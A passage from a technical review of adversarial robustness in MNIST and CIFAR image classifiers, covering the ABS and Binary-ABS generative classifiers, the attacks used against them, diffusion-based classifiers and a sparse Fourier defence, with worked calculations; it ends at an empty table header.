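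(The drawings don't stay fixed under attack, of course. The correct digit's model may find a new drawing that fits the altered image better, which helps the defender, and so may the wrong digit's, which helps the attacker.)

### Why a faint change everywhere can defeat ABS

ABS has the same weakness under ℓ∞ attacks. In *yet another broken defense*, Carlini shows an MNIST 7 altered in three ways within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3: every pixel brighter, every pixel darker, and some pixels brighter and others darker. All three still look like a 7 to a person.

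Brightening every pixel is a weak attack on ABS because it makes all ten digits fit worse by similar amounts. It changes the difference in fit between two fixed drawings only to the extent that one has more ink than the other. An attacker can do more damage by darkening the pixels where only the correct drawing has ink and brightening those where only the wrong one does, because every change then favours the wrong drawing.

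Suppose the drawings of the correct digit and a wrong digit differ at 100 pixels, where one is black and the other white, and are identical elsewhere. The image matches the correct digit's drawing at 70 of these pixels and the wrong digit's at 30. If the latent penalties are equal, the wrong digit's total penalty is higher by 70 − 30 = 40.

Flipping one of the 70 pixels reduces the gap by 2, so a sparse attack needs to flip 21 pixels to reverse it. Flipping 12 pixels leaves a gap of 16.

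An ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.3 can move all 70 pixels by 0.3 toward the wrong drawing. At each of them, the correct drawing's squared error rises from 0 to 0.09, and the wrong drawing's falls from 1 to 0.49. The correct drawing's advantage per pixel drops from 1 to 0.4, so the 70 pixels now contribute 28 to the correct digit. The other 30 still contribute 30 to the wrong digit, which wins by 2. Together, these changes have the same effect as flipping 21 pixels.

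Rounding blocks this attack almost entirely. A black pixel raised to 0.3 still rounds to 0, and a white one lowered to 0.7 still rounds to 1, so Binary-ABS receives the original image and the gap remains 40. In the ℓ∞ tests by Schott and colleagues, accuracy at a budget of 0.3 was 8% for ABS and 77% for Binary-ABS. Rounding alone accounts for much of this robustness, since adding it to an ordinary network raised accuracy in the same test from 0% to 64%.

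The exceptions are pixels that were already grey, mostly along the edges of strokes. With a budget of 0.3, the attacker can push any pixel between 0.2 and 0.8 across the threshold, and rounding then turns a small change into a complete flip. Against Binary-ABS, an ℓ∞ attack is in effect a sparse attack that can flip any number of pixels, but only grey ones. In the example, it would succeed if 21 of the 70 useful pixels were grey enough to flip.

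Rounding gives no such protection against a sparse attacker, who changes pixels from one extreme to the other. It may still help a little by making the gap larger before the attack starts. If the correct drawing is white at some pixel, the wrong one is black, and the image has a grey value of 0.7, that pixel adds 0.4 to the gap before rounding and 1 after. If the image's value is 0.3 instead, rounding changes the pixel's contribution from −0.4 to −1, so rounding helps only if most of the grey pixels are on the correct side of 0.5. This may partly explain why Binary-ABS had a higher median distance than ABS in the original pixel-count tests (36 pixels versus 22).

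Schott and colleagues also estimate an ℓ∞ lower bound, with a median of 0.06, but the formula printed in their appendix looks wrong. If the correct digit's drawing differs from the image by $a$ at some pixel, a shift of $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction raises the squared error there by $2\varepsilon|a| + \varepsilon^2$. The printed formula instead uses $a^2$ for small errors and $\varepsilon|a|$ for larger ones. It also adds these terms to the correct digit's score, as though the attack had improved the fit. Unless their program used a different expression, the 0.06 isn't a valid lower bound.

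The rounding threshold limits how well Binary-ABS can resist ℓ∞ attacks, because an attacker with a budget above 0.5 can flip every pixel, and rounding makes each change as large as possible. Schott et al. measured a median ℓ∞ distance of 0.44 for Binary-ABS, just below that threshold.

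## How ABS held up under attack and beyond MNIST

The median of 0.44 comes from an evaluation in which Schott and colleagues attacked six MNIST classifiers in all three norms. Besides ABS and Binary-ABS, they tested an ordinary convolutional network, a similar one that rounds each input pixel to black or white, a nearest-neighbour classifier, and the ℓ∞-trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

Schott et al. ran every applicable attack on each model and kept, for each image, the smallest change that any of them found. Different attacks did best on different images, so the combination was often stronger than any single attack. At a budget of 0.3, the best single ℓ∞ attack on ABS left 13% of images correctly classified, and all the attacks together left 8%.

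### Attacking a model with no ready-made gradient

PGD and related attacks could run as usual on the three networks. ABS was harder to attack because it searches for latents before it scores a digit, and standard software doesn't supply a gradient through that search. Schott and colleagues therefore used attacks that don't need that gradient. Some, such as the Boundary Attack and Pointwise, use only the predicted label. The others were numerical gradient estimation, transfer attacks and Latent Descent.

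Numerical gradient estimation measures how the score responds to a slight change in each pixel, and the attacker can use the resulting gradient in PGD or DeepFool. It is slow on ABS because one gradient for all 784 pixels takes about 63 million drawings if every run includes the full search of 80,000.

The gradient estimate also depends on the size of the pixel change. On Binary-ABS, a change too small to affect the rounding gives a gradient of zero, while a very large one gives a poor estimate of the slope. Schott and colleagues therefore repeated the attacks with several sizes. They also tried estimating the gradient from random changes to many pixels at once, which worked no better.

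For the transfer attacks, Schott and colleagues used a substitute network to compute an image perturbation, then searched for the smallest multiple of it that fooled the target model. These attacks worked badly on ABS. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, transfer attacks alone left 73% of images correctly classified, while the true figure is at most 8%.

Latent Descent is the attack that they designed for ABS itself. It slowly blends the image with a drawing of the wrong digit:

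1. Find the wrong digit whose model scores highest on the current image $x_t$, and take that model's drawing $\tilde x$.
2. Replace the image with $0.99\,x_t + 0.01\,\tilde x$.
3. Repeat both steps until the model errs.
4. Search within the last step for the point where the label changed, then search between that image and the original for a smaller change that still works.

If the drawing stayed the same, the image would be half original and half drawing after 69 steps. In practice, the drawing changes with the image, because the wrong digit's model keeps producing closer matches.

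### What the attacks found

Each entry below gives the median adversarial distance, then the robust accuracy at the budget in the column heading.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | ℓ0, 12 pixels | ℓ2, 1.5 | ℓ∞, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 9 / 19% | 1.1 / 8% | 0.08 / 0% |
| Network with rounding | 98.5% | 11 / 38% | 0.9 / 3% | 0.34 / 64% |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 10 / 34% | 1.5 / 53% | 0.19 / 22% |
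| ℓ∞-trained network | 98.8% | 4 / 0% | 1.4 / 35% | 0.34 / 88% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 22 / 78% | 2.3 / 80% | 0.23 / 8% |
| Binary-ABS | 99.0% | 36 / 82% | 1.3 / 39% | 0.44 / 77% |

Schott and colleagues describe their approach as the state of the art in all three norms, which is true of the two models as a pair but not of either one alone. ABS is strong in ℓ0 and ℓ2 but has almost no robust accuracy in ℓ∞ at 0.3. Binary-ABS is strong in ℓ0 and ℓ∞, but in ℓ2 it is only slightly more robust than the ℓ∞-trained network and less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier. An attacker who can choose the norm can therefore do well against either model.

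Binary-ABS is weaker than ABS in ℓ2 because it rounds each pixel to black or white. An attacker only has to raise a black pixel to 0.5 for the model to round it up to white. Flipping 16 black pixels this way is a change of ℓ2 size 2, while making them fully white, as an attacker on ABS would want to, is a change of size 4. After each attack on a rounding model, Schott and colleagues shrank the change without affecting the label by setting every pixel either back to its original value or to exactly 0.5.

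The ℓ2 result for Binary-ABS also raises a question about its ℓ0 result. Flipping a fully black or white pixel takes a change of at least 0.5, so an ℓ2 change of 1.3 can flip at most six of them ($1.3^2/0.5^2 \approx 6.8$). Yet the median ℓ0 distance is 36 pixels. The ℓ2 attacks may have mainly flipped grey pixels near 0.5, which takes very little change, or the ℓ0 attacks may have missed much smaller sets of pixels that would have fooled Binary-ABS. Counting the pixels that the ℓ2 attacks flipped would have settled this, but Schott and colleagues don't report that number.

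### Why the ℓ∞-trained network did worst in ℓ0

Changing a median of four pixels was enough to fool the ℓ∞-trained network, fewer than half as many as the ordinary network required. Even salt-and-pepper noise, which alters pixels at random, cut the ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy to 56% with up to 12 pixels changed, while the ordinary network's accuracy stayed at 91%.

The ℓ∞-trained network was vulnerable to flips from black to white partly because its training never changed a pixel by more than 0.3. But the ordinary network hadn't trained on flipped pixels either, so this can't explain why the ℓ∞-trained one was worse.

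Rounding the input alone didn't make a network more vulnerable to sparse attacks. Fooling the network with rounding took 11 changed pixels, slightly more than the nine for the ordinary network. Schott and colleagues point out that rounding achieves much of what ℓ∞ training does on MNIST, and in the table the network with rounding and the ℓ∞-trained network have the same median ℓ∞ distance, 0.34.

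A likelier cause is the effect seen in the linear classifiers, where resisting ℓ∞ changes meant giving a few pixels most of the weight. If ℓ∞ training does something similar to a neural network, a sparse attacker can target a few very influential pixels. This is a conjecture, because Schott and colleagues call the result overfitting to the ℓ∞ norm but don't test a mechanism.

### How moving the threshold reverses a ranking

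At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the ℓ∞-trained network is more accurate than Binary-ABS, 88% to 77%. At 0.35 the order is reversed. The ℓ∞-trained network's median adversarial perturbation is 0.34, so its accuracy at 0.35 is at most 50%, while Binary-ABS doesn't fall to 50% until its median of 0.44.

The ℓ∞-trained network loses 38 percentage points between 0.30 and 0.34, while Binary-ABS loses 27 by 0.44. The network's sudden drop comes just past 0.3, the budget that Mądry and colleagues used in training. Training doesn't reward a network for withstanding larger changes, so it can learn to ignore changes up to 0.3 and no further. Binary-ABS has no training budget. Its accuracy falls more gradually because a larger ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker flip more of the grey pixels, and images differ in how many they have.

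Schott and colleagues therefore call the ℓ∞-trained network's lead an artefact of the threshold. That is a little unfair to Mądry and colleagues, who set out to resist pixel changes of up to 0.3 and largely succeeded. Still, a digit with changes of 0.35 is about as readable as one with changes of 0.3, and an attacker has no reason to stop at the defender's limit.

Accuracy at the 12-pixel ℓ0 budget also obscures the difference between ABS and Binary-ABS. The models have similar accuracy at that budget, 78% and 82%, but their median adversarial perturbations are 22 and 36 pixels.

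### Were the attacks strong enough?

Schott and colleagues acknowledge the main doubt about these results, which is that the lack of gradients might have given ABS an unfair advantage. They respond that they used many attacks that don't need gradients, as well as Latent Descent, which they built for this model. They also promised to release the trained model so that others could attack it.

Their own results give some idea of how much an estimated gradient can miss. On the ordinary network they ran the same attacks with exact and with estimated gradients:

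| Attack on the ordinary network | Exact gradients | Estimated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 PGD | 1.1 / 13% | 1.1 / 37% |
| ℓ2 DeepFool | 1.2 / 18% | 1.3 / 30% |
| ℓ∞ PGD | 0.08 / 0% | 0.08 / 37% |
| ℓ∞ DeepFool | 0.08 / 0% | 0.09 / 0% |

The medians hardly change, but PGD with estimated gradients fails on about a third of the images even at budgets well above the median. DeepFool is affected much less. So the medians for ABS are probably more trustworthy than its robust accuracies, and running several attacks was a sensible precaution. ABS's 80% robust accuracy in ℓ2 could be too high. This isn't a concern in ℓ∞, where the attacks succeeded on nearly every image anyway.

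Other attacks were stronger than Latent Descent on both models, meaning they fooled the model with smaller perturbations. On ABS, the median ℓ2 distance was 2.7 for Latent Descent, 2.6 for the Boundary Attack and 2.4 for DeepFool with estimated gradients. On Binary-ABS, it was 2.6 for Latent Descent and 1.4 for DeepFool. These results weaken Schott et al.'s reply that they had included a tailor-made attack.

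Some calculus suggests why. ABS does have a gradient, and a simple one, as long as its search finds the best latents $z^*$. At the best latents, a tiny change to $z$ makes no difference to the score to first order, so the attacker can treat $z^*$ as fixed. For digit $c$ this gives

$$\nabla_x S_c(x) = \frac{G_c(z^*) - x}{\sigma^2}.$$

The gradient just points from the image to the digit's drawing. Latent Descent follows it for the wrong digit and ignores the correct one. To change the label, though, the attacker has to close the gap between two scores. With $y$ as the correct digit and each digit using its own best latents,

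$$\nabla_x \big[S_c(x) - S_y(x)\big] = \frac{G_c(z_c^*) - G_y(z_y^*)}{\sigma^2}.$$

The most efficient small step goes in the direction from the correct drawing to the wrong one. Latent Descent's step is that direction plus a second part, which moves the image towards the correct digit's own drawing and so raises the correct digit's score. DeepFool works with the difference between the scores, which may be why it did better. (Schott and colleagues don't analyse their attack this way.)

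A sparse attack could have used the same formula, with little computation, to start with the pixels where the two drawings differ most. The 2018 evaluation included only two ℓ0 attacks, salt-and-pepper noise and Pointwise, and neither used the formula. By comparison, it included eleven attacks or variants in ℓ2 and nine in ℓ∞. Pointwise can stop at a solution that changes more pixels than necessary, and Sparse-RS later found many more errors in both models. The ℓ0 results, for which ABS is best known in work on sparse attacks, were therefore too optimistic.

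### A white-box attack on ABS

*On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond* (Chen, Xie and Zhu, 2020) attacked ABS through its search for latents. The attack accounts for how the latents shift when the image changes. The simple gradient formula omits this shift because it assumes that the search is perfect.

In principle, an attacker could do this by differentiating through every step of the search. With hundreds of steps that takes a lot of computation, and the gradient tends to shrink towards zero along the way. Chen and colleagues shorten the path:

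1. Run the search as usual to find the best latents for the current image.
2. Take five steps away from them, making the match worse.
3. Take five steps back, and differentiate through only these last five.
4. Use the resulting gradient to adjust the image, so that it stays close to the original while the wrong digit overtakes the correct one.

They run the attack twice, once from the original image and once from an image the generative model can produce exactly, and keep the smaller change.

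Their ABS differed from the one Schott and colleagues trained. It distinguished only 3s from 5s, used a different network design, and took slightly larger images. The table gives the average ℓ2 distance for different numbers of latents per digit. Their pixels run from −1 to 1, so the distances here are halved to match the usual 0-to-1 scale.

| Latents per digit | Latent Descent | New attack |
|---|---|---|
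| 8 | 3.08 | 2.43 |
| 16 | 2.83 | 2.07 |
| 32 | 2.67 | 1.95 |

The new attack needed changes 21% to 27% smaller than the older attack did. Chen and colleagues also noticed that the older attack tended to produce blurry images, and they suggest this is because it pulls the image towards the blurry images a VAE generates.

This confirms that Latent Descent overestimates robustness, but Schott and colleagues had already brought the 2018 median down from 2.7 to 2.3 by combining it with other attacks. With eight latents, as in ABS, the new attack's average is 2.43, which is no lower. The models and images differ too much for a close comparison, but there is no sign here that the ℓ2 robustness of ABS was mostly an illusion. Chen and colleagues conclude that ABS is about as robust as adversarial training. They measured only ℓ2 changes, so their results don't show how many pixels a direct white-box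 attack on ABS would need to change.

Chen and colleagues' most useful finding may be the effect of the number of latents. The model of 3 can't generate a good 5 with eight latents, but it can with 32, and an attacker can exploit that by nudging a 5 towards an image that the model of 3 matches well. They call the regions of latent space that produce such images "holes". They tried to close these holes by requiring latents that were common in the training images, but this didn't make the model noticeably more robust. ABS therefore partly owes its robustness to the limited range of images its generative models can produce, which is fine for digits but a serious problem for photographs.

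### Why photographs are harder

In a preliminary experiment by Schott and colleagues, ABS classified only 54% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Random guessing would get 10%, and an ordinary network gets about 95%.

One obstacle is computation, because ABS needs a separate VAE and search for each class. With the same search settings, the 1,000 classes of ImageNet would take eight million drawings per photograph. Wiyatno and colleagues make this point about scaling, and add that Binary-ABS only handles greyscale images. Rounding pixels works on MNIST only because nearly all of them are already black or white, so it wouldn't suit photographs anyway.

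The scoring is a more basic obstacle. ABS measures how well a drawing matches the image by squared pixel differences, which is reasonable for white strokes on a black background. But shifting a photograph of a striped cat one pixel sideways changes many pixel values without changing anything a person would care about. A drawing of the right animal with its fur slightly out of place can therefore score worse than a blurry patch of the right colours.

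In 2020, Ju and Wagner extended ABS to more complex images with E-ABS. A doctoral thesis from Berkeley, *Generative Models as a Robust Alternative for Image Classification*, addresses the same two difficulties, the overly flexible generator and the measure of similarity. It uses the term "out-of-domain reconstructions" for the first, because a powerful generator can reproduce images unlike any it was trained on. According to the thesis, a method for suppressing these reconstructions, together with other changes, extended robust generative classifiers from simple digits to structured colour images. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the choice of similarity measure was critical, and a better one improved the classifiers significantly.

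### A related classifier that broke

Li (2018) proposed another VAE-based classifier, for MNIST and a two-class version of CIFAR-10, along with three ways of detecting attacks. The classifier's design looks similar to that of ABS, but Tramèr and colleagues broke it in their study of thirteen defences, and the reasons it failed are relevant to whether ABS would fail too.

For each possible label, Li's classifier runs an encoder on the image and the label to get a distribution over latents, then draws ten latents from it. One decoder reconstructs the image from each latent, and another guesses the label from the same latent. The score combines four terms: how well the image matches, how well the label matches, how common the latents are, and how likely the encoder was to pick them. For CIFAR-10, the classifier works on features from a pre-trained VGG network instead of pixels.

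Tramèr and colleagues first tried random changes within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 on MNIST. After a few thousand tries per image, accuracy was below 50%. This drop was mostly due to the classifier's random latents, which cause it to give a wrong answer 5% to 10% of the time even on the same unaltered image. With a 5% error rate, an attacker who submits one clean image 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one error.

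They then looked for reliable attacks. Of the four terms in the score, only the label term varied much from class to class, so they ran PGD on that term alone. They also averaged over 100 random latents instead of ten to get a steadier gradient. Accuracy fell below 5% on both datasets. The detector caught only 20% of the attacks on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10, although the attack wasn't designed to evade it.

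To also fool the detector on CIFAR-10, the attack altered the image until its VGG features matched those of a real image from another class. The stages after feature extraction then behaved as they would on an ordinary image, and the attack always succeeded. On MNIST, each attack succeeded about 90% of the time, and every time once the randomness was removed.

Tramèr and colleagues left it as an exercise for the reader whether any of these attacks would carry over to the model of Schott and colleagues. The most damaging ones have no obvious counterpart because ABS has no label decoder, doesn't use its encoder at test time, and compares pixels directly instead of the features of a vulnerable network. It keeps the image match and the latent penalty, which hardly mattered in Li's classifier. These differences make the attack unlikely to transfer directly, but they aren't evidence that ABS is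 safe from an attack aimed at the terms it does use.

We also learn little about sparse attacks from the tests of Li's classifier, because Li's evaluation covered ℓ∞ and ℓ2, and Tramèr and colleagues attacked it only in ℓ∞.

### Diffusion and autoregressive classifiers

Better generative models eventually solved the accuracy problem. In *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021) built a classifier from a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into an image by gradually removing the noise. Running this process in reverse gives the likelihood of a particular image. They trained a single network that takes the label as an extra input, because separate networks for each class, as in ABS, had too few images to learn from and overfitted. To classify a photograph, the model computes its likelihood under each of the ten labels and picks the label with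 the highest.

The classifier was 95.0% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 67% to 93% for earlier generative classifiers and 95.4% for an ordinary network in the same comparison.

This is hard because the classifier has to get a tiny part of the likelihood right, while most of what it models is background, lighting and texture. The model needs about 3.1 bits to encode each of the 3,072 values in an image, or roughly 9,500 bits in total, but telling ten equally common classes apart takes at most 3.3 bits.

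PGD attacks reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%, both with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 on the scale from 0 to 255 and with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. A leading adversarially trained classifier kept 67% accuracy under one of these attacks and 82% under the other. Zimmermann and colleagues computed real gradients through the whole model. A single forward and backward pass took about 90 minutes, so they tested only 216 images, but the small sample hardly matters when the model classified none of them correctly.

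The people who ran this test, Schott among them, suggest two possible reasons why the robustness of ABS didn't carry over. The first is that the two models measure similarity differently. The ℓ2 bound for ABS follows from scoring images by squared distance, and a diffusion model's likelihood offers no such guarantee. The second is based on Chen and colleagues' finding that ABS was more robust with fewer latents. ABS has eight per digit, while this diffusion model has as many as the image has values.

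They could also rule out a third explanation. Some earlier generative models gave a higher likelihood to a blend of two photographs than to either photograph, which suggested that they had not learned what real images look like. The diffusion model correctly gave blends a lower likelihood, but it was still easy to fool.

Zimmermann and colleagues didn't test their model against ℓ0 attacks. The argument for expecting ABS to resist these attacks doesn't apply to their model, because nothing limits how much one pixel can change the likelihood in a diffusion model. Given the model's failure in the other two norms, there is no particular reason to expect it to be robust in ℓ0.

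Others have kept trying to make generative classifiers work on photographs. *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* presents one trained on ImageNet, and cites earlier work in which such models could detect attacked images on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. *A Robust Adversarial Ensemble with Causal (Feature Interaction) Interpretations for Image Classification* (2024) reports better robustness than competing methods to white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, without adversarial training. Li's classifier also looked robust to white-box attacks until Tramèr and colleagues designed one for it, so the ensemble needs to be tested against an attack designed for it before anyone relies on this result.

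More recent interest has shifted to robustness when the test data differ from the training data, for example when familiar objects appear in unfamiliar settings. *Generative Classifiers* (2025) compares ordinary classifiers with generative ones, which use diffusion models for images and autoregressive models for text. An autoregressive model predicts each word from the words before it, and multiplying the predicted probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole text under each label. The generative classifiers performed better as the test data moved further from the training data.

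That is an advantage, but nobody chooses such changes to cause an error, and a classifier can handle them well and still fail under attack. The diffusion classifier of Zimmermann and colleagues was 76.2% accurate on CIFAR-10 images with noise, blur and other common corruptions, slightly better than the ordinary network's 74.4%, but PGD still fooled it every time.

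## Removing corrupted pixels with a sparse Fourier transform

ABS has to learn what each digit looks like, but the sparse Fourier defence assumes only that an image is mostly smooth and that the attacker has changed few of its pixels. Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas (2018), in *Thwarting Adversarial Examples*, use these two assumptions to estimate which pixels are corrupt and repair them, then give the repaired image to an ordinary neural network. They had physical attacks in mind, such as graffiti-like marks on road signs, eyeglasses that fool face recognition, and a printed patch that makes classifiers label an image as a toaster.

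### Few waves and few pixels

The defence uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites an image as a sum of fixed wave patterns. A 28-by-28 image uses 784 patterns, ranging from a uniform grey through broad bands of light and dark to a fine checkerboard. The image's 784 coefficients give the amount of each pattern, and the inverse transform recovers the image exactly from them.

Most natural images have a few large coefficients and many close to zero, and JPEG compression saves space by discarding the small ones. Bafna and colleagues keep the 40 largest for MNIST and the 35 largest for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

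A corrupted pixel does the opposite. Turning one pixel from black to white changes nearly all 784 coefficients, but none by more than about 0.07. The clean image therefore consists of few waves, and the attacker's change consists of few pixels. The classifier receives the sum of the two,

$$y = F^{-1}\hat x + e,$$

where $\hat x$ holds the clean image's coefficients, $F$ is the matrix of the transform, and $e$ is the attacker's change, with at most $t$ non-zero entries. The defender sees only $y$ and has to work out both parts.

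### Iterative hard thresholding

Bafna and colleagues separate the two parts with iterative hard thresholding (IHT), an existing algorithm. "Hard thresholding" means keeping the largest entries of a list and setting the rest to zero. The algorithm needs three numbers in advance: how many coefficients to keep ($k$), how many pixels the attacker may have changed ($t$), and how many passes to make ($T$).

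1. Start with $\hat x = 0$ and $e = 0$.
2. Subtract the current estimate of $e$ from the received image, apply the transform, and keep the $k$ largest coefficients: $\hat x_{\text{new}} = \text{top}_k\big(F(y - e)\big)$.
3. Turn the old $\hat x$ back into an image, subtract it from the received image, and keep the $t$ largest differences: $e_{\text{new}} = \text{top}_t\big(y - F^{-1}\hat x\big)$.
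4. Replace both old estimates with the new ones and go back to step 2, for $T$ passes in total. Return $\hat x$.

Suppose a strip has ten pixels, each with a value of 0.4. One of the strip's ten wave patterns is flat, so the coefficient of that pattern describes the whole strip and $k = 1$. The attacker sets one pixel to 1, adding 0.6 to its value, so $t = 1$. Keeping only the largest coefficient then replaces every pixel with the strip's average.

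| Pass | Estimated brightness (true value 0.4) | Estimated corruption (true value 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.406 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.396 | 0.594 |
| 5 | 0.4006 | 0.604 |

In the first pass, the algorithm averages nine pixels at 0.4 and one at 1 to get a brightness estimate of 0.46. The previous brightness estimate was zero, so it attributes the bright pixel's entire value to the attacker. In the second pass, it subtracts that value, which makes the pixel black and lowers the average to 0.36. It also subtracts the first pass's average from the bright pixel's original value to get a corruption estimate of 0.54. From then on, the errors in both estimates shrink tenfold every two passes.

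Averaging the strip would have given 0.46. If the attacker could set the pixel to 5 instead of 1, the average would be 0.86, but IHT would still get back to 0.4 after a few more passes. Bafna and colleagues stress the advantage that the correction depends on the number of pixels the attacker changed, not on the size of the changes.

If $t$ is smaller than the number of pixels the attacker changed, the algorithm must leave some of the corruption in the image. If $t$ is too large, the algorithm also removes real details that the $k$ waves don't reproduce. A real white dot on the strip would disappear just as the attacker's did, because the two look the same in the image.

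### Why the network learns from compressed images

IHT returns only $k$ coefficients, so the repaired image is always a slightly blurry, compressed version of the original. Bafna and colleagues therefore train the network on images reduced to their top $k$ coefficients. This lowers accuracy by less than 1 percentage point on MNIST and less than 2.5 on Fashion-MNIST.

Bafna et al. recover only the large coefficients because the small ones are hard to tell apart from the attacker's changes. If they tried to recover the full image, the error would be at least proportional to the combined size of the small coefficients, even if the attacker changed only one pixel. Recovering only the large coefficients allows a much smaller error when the image is big enough.

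Bafna et al. argue that compression without the IHT correction isn't sufficient, because one pixel with an extremely large value would distort the top coefficients. This is true in general, but an MNIST pixel can't exceed 1, and flipping one barely changes any coefficient. Their experiments compare clean images, attacked images, and attacked images after correction, but not attacked images that were only compressed. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement comes from IHT and how much from compression blurring away the corrupted pixels.

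### The recovery theorem

Split the clean coefficients into the $k$ largest, $\hat x_{\text{head}}$, and the rest, $\hat x_{\text{tail}}$. The theorem covers any orthonormal transform, meaning one that preserves ℓ2 length, whose matrix entries are all of order $1/\sqrt n$ for an image with $n$ pixels. The DCT and the Fourier transform both qualify. After a number of passes that grows only with the logarithm of the sizes of the image and the corruption, the theorem gives

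$$\|\hat x^{[T]} - \hat x_{\text{head}}\|_\infty = O\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{t}{n}}\;\|\hat x_{\text{tail}}\|_2\right), \qquad \|\hat x^{[T]} - \hat x_{\text{head}}\|_2 = O\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{kt}{n}}\;\|\hat x_{\text{tail}}\|_2\right).$$

The $O$ hides a constant factor. If the image has exactly $k$ non-zero coefficients, the tail is zero and the recovery is exact, however the attacker chose the pixels and their values. The statement includes no limit on $t$, but the proof requires $t$ to be at most some fraction of $n/k$.

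The proof starts from an uncertainty principle, which makes precise the idea that an image can't be concentrated in a few waves and in a few pixels at once. Let $\alpha$ be the largest entry of the matrix. If $\hat x$ has only $k$ non-zero coefficients, then no pixel of the image $F^{-1}\hat x$ is larger than

$$\alpha\sqrt{k}\,\|\hat x\|_2.$$

This holds because each pixel is a sum of $k$ terms, each at most $\alpha$ times a coefficient, and the sum of $k$ numbers is at most $\sqrt k$ times their ℓ2 norm.

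The waves and the corruption must also be unable to cancel each other. If two different pairs of waves and corrupted pixels produced the same image, no algorithm could tell which pair was correct, and the difference between the pairs would be a non-zero combination of waves and pixels that sums to zero. The restricted isometry property rules out such combinations by requiring that, for every $\hat x$ with at most $3k$ non-zero coefficients and every $e$ with at most $3t$ non-zero pixels, the length of $F^{-1}\hat x + e$ is within 10% of $\sqrt{\|\hat x\|_2^2 + \|e\|_2^2}$.

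If waves and pixels never overlapped, the two lengths would be equal. By the uncertainty principle, no pixel of the wave image is large, so its overlap with a few corrupted pixels is small:

$$\|F^{-1}\hat x + e\|_2^2 \;\ge\; \|\hat x\|_2^2 + \|e\|_2^2 - 6\alpha\sqrt{kt}\,\|\hat x\|_2\|e\|_2 \;\ge\; \big(1 - 3\alpha\sqrt{kt}\big)\big(\|\hat x\|_2^2 + \|e\|_2^2\big).$$

(The printed proof calls the upper limit immediate, but relies on an equality that is false. The overlap argument proves that side too.)

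When this property holds, each pass of IHT at least halves the influence of the starting error, until the remaining error is at most four times the length of the tail. This is a known theorem from compressed sensing, the field that reconstructs sparse signals from limited measurements.

The last step tightens that bound. Any error left in $e$ affects at most $2t$ pixels, and by the uncertainty principle such an error spreads thinly over all the coefficients, so each is off by only order $\sqrt{t/n}$ times the tail.

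This step has a gap. Bafna and colleagues treat it as trivial that if every coefficient is nearly right, the top $k$ are too. Suppose $k = 1$ and the two largest coefficients are 1.000 and 0.999. An error of 0.001 in each can reverse their order, and the algorithm then keeps the wrong wave. Unlike the cruder bound of four times the tail, the sharper bound needs a clear difference in size between the coefficients that are kept and those that are dropped.

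### The constants for a 28-by-28 image

A theorem with hidden constants may guarantee nothing for an image of a particular size. Bafna and colleagues don't work out the constants, but the proof above makes it easy. For lengths to stay within 10%, squared lengths must not fall below 81% of their ideal value, so the proof needs

$$3\alpha\sqrt{kt} \le 0.19.$$

The largest entry of an orthonormal matrix for 784 pixels is at least $1/28$. With an ideal matrix, where $\alpha = 1/28$, and with $k = 40$ and $t = 1$, the left side is 0.68, more than three times the limit. The DCT's largest entry is about $1/14$, which gives 1.36. The proof therefore doesn't cover the MNIST experiments, even for an attacker who changes a single pixel. It would require an image of about 100 by 100 pixels with the ideal matrix, or about 200 by 200 with the DCT, and 40 coefficients would still have to be enough to represent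 the larger image.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so recovery may still succeed when the condition fails. The ten-pixel strip also fails it, with a value of at least 0.95, yet IHT recovered the strip. A less demanding condition is enough to guarantee that only one explanation of the image exists. Two explanations of the same image can differ in at most $2k$ waves and $2t$ pixels, and the overlap argument rules out a second explanation whenever $2\alpha\sqrt{kt} < 1$. For the DCT with $k = 40$, this holds for one corrupted pixel (0.90) but not for two (1.28). So if an image has exactly 40 non-zero coefficients and one corrupted pixel, only one answer is possible, although this doesn't prove that IHT finds it.

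The sharper bound would be no better than the cruder one at this size anyway. With the constants filled in and the ideal matrix, it allows an ℓ2 error of 1.3 times the tail for one corrupted pixel and 4 times for ten.

### Nearly the right image, but the wrong label

Even where the theorem applies, it only limits the error in the recovered coefficients, so an attacker may still be able to change the label. The repaired image lies within some distance of the compressed original, and a network can have adversarial examples within that distance.

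The ordinary MNIST network that Schott and colleagues tested had a median ℓ2 distance of 1.1. The cruder bound guarantees an error below 1.1 only if the tail is shorter than 0.275. A digit with 100 white pixels has length 10, so 40 smooth waves would have to capture all but about 0.08% of its squared length, which is unlikely for pen strokes with sharp edges.

Before the paper was published, one reviewer called the method a clever use of compressed sensing but objected that the theory doesn't quite imply a defence (NIPS, 2018). The reviewer pointed out that the corrected images contained visible artefacts, which an attacker who knew the method might exploit. The reviewer still held this view after reading the reply, because the theorem allows small errors in every coefficient and small errors are known to fool networks. Another reviewer noted that the algorithm always gives the same output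 for the same input, and asked whether someone could design an image that became harmful once repaired.

*Reverse Engineering ℓp attacks* (Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal, 2022) makes a similar point about the whole field, that most results concern reconstruction rather than classification. Its method chooses the label as part of the recovery. It tries to express the received image as a combination of training images plus a combination of known attack patterns, using as few classes and attack types as possible, and labels the image with the class whose training images it used. The experiments cover ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, so they don't measure how well the method works against an attacker who can change only a limited number of pixels.

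### Results against attacks on the network alone

Bafna and colleagues tested the defence against the Carlini-Wagner ℓ0 attack and JSMA, each with randomly chosen target labels, and against the toaster patch. They made the adversarial images by attacking the network without its correction step and applied the correction afterwards, so the attacks were not optimised against the defence.

| Test | Clean images | Attacked | Attacked, then corrected |
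|---|---|---|---|
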